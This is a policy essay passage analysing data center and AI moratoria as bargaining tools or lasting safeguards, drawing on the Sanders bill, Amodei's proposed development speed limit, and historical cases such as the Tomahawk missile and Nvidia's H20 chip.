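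But the explanation doesn't cover companies that both build data centers and train frontier models, such as Google and Meta. They can make safety promises without waiting for a law. Seven companies did so at the White House in 2023, and sixteen promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish plans for managing severe risks. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month when Italy required it. Legislatures can also act without pressure from a moratorium. California's and New York's both passed safety bills for frontier developers in 2025, before the first calls for a national halt on data centers.

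A better explanation is that hardly anyone with the power to stop construction has asked for safer models. Hochul wants power supplies and community payments, Hawley wants stable electricity rates, and Pallone wants rules on pollution, sites and utility bills. The Garante asked for privacy measures because it is a privacy regulator. Officials tend to demand what their voters complain about and what the law lets them regulate, which for a zoning board means noise and water. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does demand AI legislation, but its sponsors don't have the votes to stop construction.

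It is still unclear whether an official with authority over AI models could use a halt to make them safer. The Italian case is encouraging because a regulator with clear conditions and legal power got results in weeks, but the changes it got quickly were easy to make. Thorough safety testing would cost a frontier developer much more than adding a privacy notice and a button, and nobody has yet delayed a model's release to get it.

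The pressure could also be having effects that aren't public. A lobbyist who took Brad Carson's warning about the Sanders bill seriously might quietly stop fighting a testing requirement. Evidence of this would be a company dropping its opposition to a particular safety bill soon after a moratorium gained support, or an executive admitting the connection. Neither has come to light, but it would be surprising if either had so soon after the November election.

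## How to tell a bargaining tool from a policy meant to last

A governor, a union and the neighbors of a proposed site may all support the same halt on data centers but react differently to an offer from the companies. To tell these supporters apart, it helps to ask whether they would lift the ban if their demand were met, and whether they would be content to keep it if talks failed for good.

| | Content to keep the ban if talks fail | Not content to keep it |
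|---|---|---|
| Would lift it in return for the demand | Temporary safeguard, worth keeping until its condition is met | Pure bargaining tool |
| Would not lift it | Policy wanted for itself | Symbolic demand |

A pure bargaining tool hurts the people who use it, so they want to end it whether they win or lose. For example, a town that wants a data center's taxes might block construction to get better terms. Supporters of a temporary safeguard think an activity is too dangerous until someone meets a condition, and would rather wait than go ahead before then. In Herzog and Parson's classification, most supporters of risk-management moratoria think this way, while supporters of principled-conflict moratoria want the policy for its own sake.

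People making a symbolic demand would refuse to trade the ban away, but they wouldn't like living under it either. Their position makes more sense if they value the demand more than the ban, since the demand itself can rally voters or show where a politician stands.

Companies have the most reason to negotiate with supporters of a temporary safeguard. These supporters can credibly threaten to keep the ban, because they prefer it to getting nothing, and credibly promise to lift it once their condition is met, because that condition is what they wanted. In the earlier example, data centers created a value of 100 and industry could earn 60 elsewhere. The public got only 10 from bargaining because the ban left it 20 worse off. If the public instead valued the halt at 20, it would get 30 under Nash's rule. If it valued the halt at more than 40, industry couldn't offer enough to make lifting the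 ban worthwhile.

### Signs of willingness to trade

Supporters may not know the answers to these hypothetical questions, and they have reasons to answer dishonestly. The terms of a ban provide some evidence of whether it is meant to last.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A stated price | Supporters would trade the ban for it | They may have picked a price they expect the other side to refuse |
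| A condition the target can meet | Supporters want compliance more than the halt | Its absence may only mean that they are starting high |
| Someone with the power to lift the ban | A deal could take effect | That person may not want to lift it, or may lose the next election |
| A deadline | Supporters expect the halt to end | Legislators can renew it, or may have lacked the votes for a longer one |
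| A scope that matches the demand or the danger | A match to the demand suggests bargaining, and a match to the danger suggests a safeguard | A broad scope may be an opening bid or careless drafting |

A moratorium's scope can help show whether it is a bargaining tool or a policy meant to last. A halt on data centers to win lower electricity bills puts pressure on the developers who can pay. If the aim is to prevent an uncontrollable model, a halt on training targets the danger itself, and its supporters might want it even if the companies had nothing to offer.

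How a ban's supporters respond to an offer is better evidence of whether they would trade it away than what they announce beforehand, because announcements can be strategic. A legislator who would gladly lift a ban in return for cheaper electricity has to look content to keep it forever, or companies will wait for her to give up. Opponents who would never accept a data center can offer terms just to look reasonable. Whaling countries learned more about the whaling moratorium from its supporters' response to favorable scientific advice than from the original promise to review it.

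### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. The bill could therefore apply to a fairly small building full of AI chips or a large one that runs no AI.

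The halt would stop upgrades to existing data centers as well as new construction. It has no exemption for projects already under way, so developers couldn't protect themselves by pouring foundations early, the defense Schelling recommended. The definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones might count as an upgrade. If so, companies that already own large data centers would gain less from a halt that held back their rivals.

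Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that ensure eight things. Nat Purser lists six of them, leaving out wealth sharing and environmental protection.

| What the laws must ensure | What a company could do by itself |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | Let outsiders test its models |
| Policies exist to prevent job displacement | Keep its own staff, but not other employers' |
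| The public shares in AI companies' wealth | Give away money or shares |
| New data centers don't raise utility bills | Pay for the power lines and plants it needs |
| They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Use clean power and less water |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Leave when a community objects |
| They receive no government subsidy | Decline tax breaks |
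| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | Sign agreements with unions |

A company could do much to meet most of these conditions at its own sites, but that wouldn't end the halt, because the bill requires Congress to pass laws. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so the halt would stay in force if Congress met all eight conditions but left out that provision.

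One Congress can't bind the next, so a later one could end the halt with a law that met only two of the eight conditions, or none. The conditions are therefore the sponsors' opening demand, and companies would presumably lobby for the least demanding law that contained the sentence needed to end the halt.

The export provisions would be harder to escape. The secretary of commerce would have to block shipments of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country could qualify at first, so the ban would cut off American allies along with China. It has no end date and would continue after construction resumed in the United States, so even if Nvidia supported every concession Congress wanted, it would still have to wait for foreign legislatures to act.

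Mother Jones (2026) describes the halt as open-ended and quotes Sanders as saying that a moratorium "will give us the time" to work out how to make AI safe. His office calls it a reasonable pause that would give democracy a chance to catch up. If the sponsors mean what they say, the halt is a temporary safeguard that they would keep until the laws passed and then lift.

The scope fits that purpose badly in one respect, because companies could keep training new models in existing data centers during the halt and release them without the federal review the bill calls for. Stopping construction would pressure AI companies to accept that review by depriving them of future computing power, but it would give the public little protection in the meantime. For AI safety, then, the bill would work better as leverage than as a safeguard.

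The bill has also had little chance of passing. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists Sanders as the Senate bill's only sponsor and shows no action after the day he introduced it. The sponsors may sincerely want a safeguard, but for now the bill is mainly a symbolic demand.

### Purser's objections and the replies

Purser compares the bill to a difficult pool shot off two cushions. It regulates buildings to limit computing power, which is meant to slow AI, and it loses force at each step. A reader commenting on Asterisk's site thought she had underestimated the export controls, which in the reader's view made the bill "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering." Purser agreed that it would slow AI a little if it could pass. The bill's wording supports the reader, since the halt would cover upgrades and projects under way as well as new buildings.

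She also thinks the definition of an AI data center is too broad. She writes in Asterisk that AI made up about a quarter of data center work in 2025, and that ordinary cloud companies also use powerful server racks. Defenders could answer that inspectors can easily measure power and cooling, while a company can hide what its computers are doing. That is a reasonable defense of the 20-megawatt test, but it doesn't justify leaving "at scale" undefined.

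Another objection is that AI safety is an afterthought. In February, after Denver announced a moratorium, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. Purser points out that the statement starts with the environment and electricity costs and mentions AI safety last, although Denver's concerns were land and power. The reader replied that the March bill opens with warnings about catastrophe from leaders in AI. Purser answered that its legally binding provisions still focus heavily on labor and resources.

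The bill's text mostly supports her. Only one of the eight conditions directly concerns the safety of AI products. The bill also requires quarterly reports on each data center. These must cover eleven subjects, including noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not which models the center trains or how well they have been tested. Still, the number of clauses doesn't show which ones the sponsors would insist on. The reader thought safety mattered most to Sanders, but nobody has yet made him an offer that would reveal his priorities.

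Purser would rather use American control over advanced chips to get other countries to cooperate on AI safety. The reader replied that this control is already eroding because China is doing all it can to catch up. But if time is short, the United States has reason to ask for less. A government that would accept safety tests might refuse American-style labor rules, and under the bill it could not buy chips without both.

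Purser wants Congress to protect whistleblowers, improve unemployment insurance and fund an institute with the power to require tests of frontier models, instead of passing a moratorium. These measures would address several of Sanders's concerns more directly. Supporters of using a moratorium as leverage can fairly ask why Congress would pass them without more pressure. But the moratorium bill needs at least as many votes as the measures it is supposed to produce.

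Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* that a national halt would override local control over what gets built. The bill calls for a community veto over data centers, but a town that wanted a data center couldn't have one until the halt ended.

### Other current proposals

Frank Pallone's threat looks more like a pure bargaining tool, since he has said what he wants in exchange and would seek it before any halt. But given the opposition to data centers in his district, he might be content to keep a moratorium.

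New York's pause has most of the features of a temporary safeguard, including an end date and rules in preparation. But many voters wouldn't want a data center nearby even after the pause ends, so they want the pause for its own sake.

Proposals to prohibit superintelligence differ in whether they include a condition for ending the ban. The 2025 statement quoted in Sanders's data center bill would keep the ban until there was both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe. That makes it a temporary safeguard, although its supporters would need to decide how to measure consensus. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a similar condition. The ban in the Sanders and Casar bill has none, which makes it a policy sought for its own sake.

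Dario Amodei made a narrower proposal at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause on AI development as infeasible and undesirable but asks for a legal speed limit. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without human involvement or understanding.

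Amodei's proposal is probably meant to last. Each wait would end after a set time, but the rule would apply again to the next big advance, and he doesn't offer to drop it in return for anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause. Those are the protections an AI company would most obviously ask Congress to weaken in a trade. Amodei could still be hoping that a mild rule will prevent a harsher one, and nothing in the proposal would show it.

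Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure to keep up with competitors. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

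The effects on dangerous capabilities may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both analyses use the forecasting model from Lifland's AI Futures Project, so their broad agreement is weak confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

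Lifland and his colleagues would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. By the table, this plan would wrongly count as a symbolic demand, because the restraint would continue if China agreed and end if it refused. The table suits a halt that one side imposes on another. When rivals restrain themselves, each wants the other's restraint in return, so the halt continues if they reach a deal and ends if they don't.

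### How American cruise missiles stopped being a bargaining chip

A bargaining tool can become a lasting policy if it attracts supporters who want it for its own sake. This happened to a weapon the United States developed partly to trade away.

In June 1972, a month after the first Soviet-American agreements to limit nuclear weapons, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed a long-range nuclear cruise missile for submarines. According to *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980), neither Laird nor his research director had a convincing military reason for it. The Soviet Union had apparently refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and American officials thought it would keep refusing unless the United States had similar weapons to limit.

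Engel's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* recounts that a navy captain telephoned Walter Locke, the future program manager, that month. The captain wanted Locke to spend the money on work the navy could use afterward, which implied that the Pentagon expected the program to last only a year. Many admirals would have welcomed its end, since a long-range missile might compete with aircraft carriers for missions and money.

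But the missile soon gained supporters. William Clements, the deputy defense secretary, championed it as advanced technology at a low price. Officers who wanted an anti-ship missile saw that a nuclear program could pay for most of its development. The missile's mission was still vague in 1974, which Engel thinks helped because different groups could support it for different reasons.

By early 1975 the Soviet Union was seriously worried about the missile, which made it valuable as a bargaining chip. But Huisken found that growing enthusiasm for the missile in the United States and among its allies had left American negotiators less and less room to limit it. According to the Naval Submarine League, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger tentatively agreed in early 1976 to keep the missile, by then called the Tomahawk, off submarines and to allow only ten on each of ten cruisers. No treaty adopted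 those terms.

The United States thereby lost a chance to limit a new kind of weapon before both sides had it. In February 1979, American officials revealed that the Soviet Union was testing an air-launched cruise missile over distances of about 750 miles. Huisken thinks the Soviets had committed themselves to such weapons by 1975 or 1976. The United States had been cutting its air defenses and now faced pressure to rebuild them. The Soviets might have built the missiles anyway. Americans who had wanted their own missile for itself got a useful weapon, whose non-nuclear version the United States fired in the 1991 Gulf War, but those who had wanted to trade it for limits didn't get them.

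### How a limit on Nvidia's H20 chip became negotiable

The reverse can also happen. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market and limited its performance to comply with American export rules. In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip in China, because Chinese supercomputers might use it. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in chips and purchase commitments.

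Three months later, the administration said it would grant the licenses. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the limit as a negotiating chip, although he had told Congress in June that the government wasn't trading chips for rare earths. The limit may have been a bargaining tool all along, in which case Bessent had concealed its purpose, or officials may have imposed it for security and then noticed that China would make concessions to have it lifted.

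The United States got some magnets, but China announced much wider limits on rare earths in October and suspended them only after more talks. Nvidia gained little at first because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

The greater damage was probably to the credibility of other export controls. Once officials have traded away one security rule, China has reason to bargain over the next. Allies that the United States asks to adopt the same controls also have less reason to give up sales if Washington might drop the controls in a deal.

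The magnets also did not reduce the danger the limit was meant to address. A moratorium on frontier AI could end the same way if a government imposed it for safety and then lifted it in exchange for cheaper electricity.

### When supporters want different things

Much of the support for a data center moratorium comes from people who would disagree about when to lift it. Jacobin admires a movement that includes suburban homeowners in Missouri and conservative farmers in Michigan, and wants to use their resistance to win democratic control of AI. Some of the homeowners and farmers may just want the data center to go away. A construction union wants developers to hire its members, so it needs the data center to be built eventually. NYC-DSA Tech Action's *National Data Center Moratorium* reproduces a letter to Congress that calls for a halt until there are "adequate regulations". The letter's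 signatories could accept that phrase without agreeing on what was adequate.

One of Purser's readers thinks such an alliance is useful in itself, because it introduces people worried about jobs or the environment to the wider risks of AI. The reader compares it to the campaign for more housing, which unites developers, young renters and some socialists. But everyone in the housing campaign wants more homes, while opponents of data centers may disagree about whether any should be built.

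Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and 60 of them vote for a moratorium. Of these, 25 want lower electricity bills, 20 want safety tests for AI models and 15 want no data centers. The companies then offer to pay for all the power they use. This satisfies the 25 members who wanted lower bills, and together with the 40 who opposed the moratorium, they have 65 votes to lift it. The 20 who wanted safety tests helped put pressure on the companies but get no tests.

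Requiring more votes to lift the halt would protect those 20 members, but the companies might then offer nothing. If lifting it took three quarters of the votes, as in the whaling commission, the companies could expect to still need ten more votes after paying for the electricity.

Supporters could instead write separate moratoria, each with its own condition. A halt on construction would end when developers paid for their electricity, and a halt on training would end when an agency approved safety tests. Nobody could then end the training halt by offering cheaper electricity. But each measure would need its own majority, and in this example the members who care most about safety have only 20 votes.
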